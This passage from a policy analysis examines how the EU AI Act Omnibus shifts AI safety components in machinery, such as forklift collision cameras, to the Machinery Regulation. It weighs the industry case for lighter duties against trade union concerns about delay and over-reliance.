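The Commission must then use delegated acts to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission adopts these detailed rules itself, but Parliament or the Council can block them. The rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

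These delegated acts have to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out. The Commission would therefore need to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If the Commission is late, a gas monitor will have to meet the AI Act's requirements, but a camera in a robot cell will have no equivalent requirements to meet.

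Until machinery standards on AI exist, a manufacturer may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that it meets the new requirements. So far this is of limited help. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. That standard can help a company organise its work, but it does not limit how many people a camera may miss.

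The Omnibus may also help manufacturers collect evidence. A new Article 60a allows member states to permit tests of high-risk AI for Section B products under real conditions before sale. These tests could expose a person detector to the varied workers, clothing and lighting that a laboratory lacks, provided another safeguard protects the people in the test.

### The case for lighter duties

VDMA, the German mechanical engineering industry association, argued for the move to Section B. Its main reason, according to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, is that EU law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI, so a second set of rules would add paperwork without adding safety. In its *Short Position*, written during the negotiations, VDMA even preferred the original Act to a complicated compromise.

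The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. This is a lobby group's upper estimate, and it covers only duplicated costs, not the cost of making the AI safe. A fixed cost of that size would matter most for specialised machines made in small numbers, since it adds €12,000 per machine when spread over 50 machines and €120 when spread over 5,000.

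VDMA also wanted to narrow the definition of a safety component by borrowing a condition from the Machinery Regulation. Either the product must be able to function without the part, or ordinary parts must be able to replace it. This would have narrowed the purpose route for parts that do two jobs, such as sensors that a driverless truck uses both to navigate and to avoid people. Pure safeguards would still have qualified, such as a camera that only stops a robot when somebody enters, because the robot can work without it. VDMA therefore objected mainly to double regulation.

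The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) also wants fewer AI systems classified as high-risk. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), DIHK's July 2026 response to the draft guidelines, would exclude systems that mainly improve efficiency, including many that predict maintenance needs. But DIHK asks the Commission to explicitly name emergency-stop mechanisms and collision-avoidance systems in machinery as potentially high-risk.

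In its comments on the consequence route, DIHK proposes a different test for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. An AI system would count as a safety component only if it has material control over a safety-critical function and its failure could cause direct and foreseeable harm. The assessment would also consider back-up systems, human oversight and independent layers of protection. In a robot cell, the same reasoning would distinguish a camera that triggers stops in addition to those of a light curtain from a camera that replaces the light curtain.

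This distinction makes engineering sense, but only if the back-up stays independent and in good repair. Any rule that takes back-up layers into account would therefore have to require manufacturers to show that the layers work without the AI, and users to maintain them as if there were no AI.

DIHK also warns that, because developers change AI systems often, the duty to keep the documentation current could delay beneficial improvements. The AI Act's transitional rule may add to this problem for products in Section A, such as the gas monitor. If the first unit of a model goes on sale before August 2028, the manufacturer can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, but a significant change to the design ends this exemption. Retraining the network might count as such a change. A manufacturer that discovers a gap in detection would then have a financial reason to leave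 the network as it is.

### The unions' forklift

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) fears that the move to Section B will weaken protection. In Social Europe, Ståhl and Romani of the ETUC imagined a near miss in August 2026 involving a forklift with an AI system meant to detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise the person, and the driver brakes by hand just in time. Afterwards nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault, because there is no record.

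The AI Act's obligations for safety components in machinery had not yet started to apply, although Ståhl and Romani write that they "no longer apply". The Omnibus postponed them to August 2028, for lifts and pressure equipment too. Workers lose one year of these protections compared with the original timetable if the Commission meets its deadline, and could lose much more if the new rules are late or weaker. The ETUC therefore has good reason to demand a timetable and a part in the drafting.

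The amended definition still covers the forklift's braking system, because the system's purpose is to prevent injury, although the unions also worry that a narrower definition could exclude it. The second condition is a greater obstacle, because an ordinary forklift is on neither list in the Machinery Regulation. Its braking system would probably not have been high-risk even under the original Act, unless it counted as self-evolving. A union that wants these duties to apply to forklifts would therefore do better to seek a change to the lists, or a clear answer on whether frozen networks count as self-evolving.

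Another gap, which Ståhl and Romani do not mention, concerns employers who use high-risk AI. The AI Act requires them, among other duties, to inform workers and their representatives before introducing it at the workplace. The article that sets out these duties no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machines, and the new machinery rules do not have to reflect it. Other workplace safety laws still require employers to inform and train their staff, but they do not deal specifically with AI.

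### Weighing delay against dependence

The best argument for lighter duties is that a safeguard protects nobody until it is in use. Suppose a group of forklifts without cameras injures 100 people a year. A simple camera available now would prevent 20 of these injuries a year, while a thoroughly assessed version would prevent 30 but arrive a year later. Waiting would allow 20 more injuries in the first year and prevent 10 more in each later year, so it would take two more years to make up for the delay. If the assessment did not improve the camera, those 20 injuries would never be offset.

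The calculation changes if drivers and pedestrians come to depend on the camera and take less care. Suppose that injuries would then rise to 130 if the camera did nothing. The simple version prevents a fifth of these, which leaves 104, more than with no camera. The assessed version leaves 91. In this case, waiting a year is better from the start.

All these figures are invented, because there is too little evidence on over-reliance around industrial vehicles to provide real ones. But they show that the dispute depends on how much an assessment improves the product and how much people change their behaviour. In the unions' own example, the colleague escaped because the driver was still watching, and a driver who had learned to trust the automatic brake might have reacted too late.

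People's dependence on safeguards is also the best reason for the purpose route. When a manufacturer sells a product as a safeguard, buyers and workers will rely on it, even if it was originally meant as an extra. Exempting every AI system that can only reduce risk would exempt the products that people are most likely to trust with their lives. Someone would also have to decide in advance that a product only reduces risk, which is the claim the assessment is supposed to test.

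Not every safeguard necessarily needs the same amount of evidence. For all of them, the Commission could require logs, a statement of what the system fails to detect, and reports of serious incidents. These requirements would help investigators in the forklift case and should delay a product relatively little. The Commission could reserve the most demanding proof of reliability for AI that replaces or can override a conventional safeguard. The Omnibus leaves some room for this because the new machinery rules have to reflect the "relevant" requirements of the AI Act, although the overall level of protection must remain consistent with the Act.
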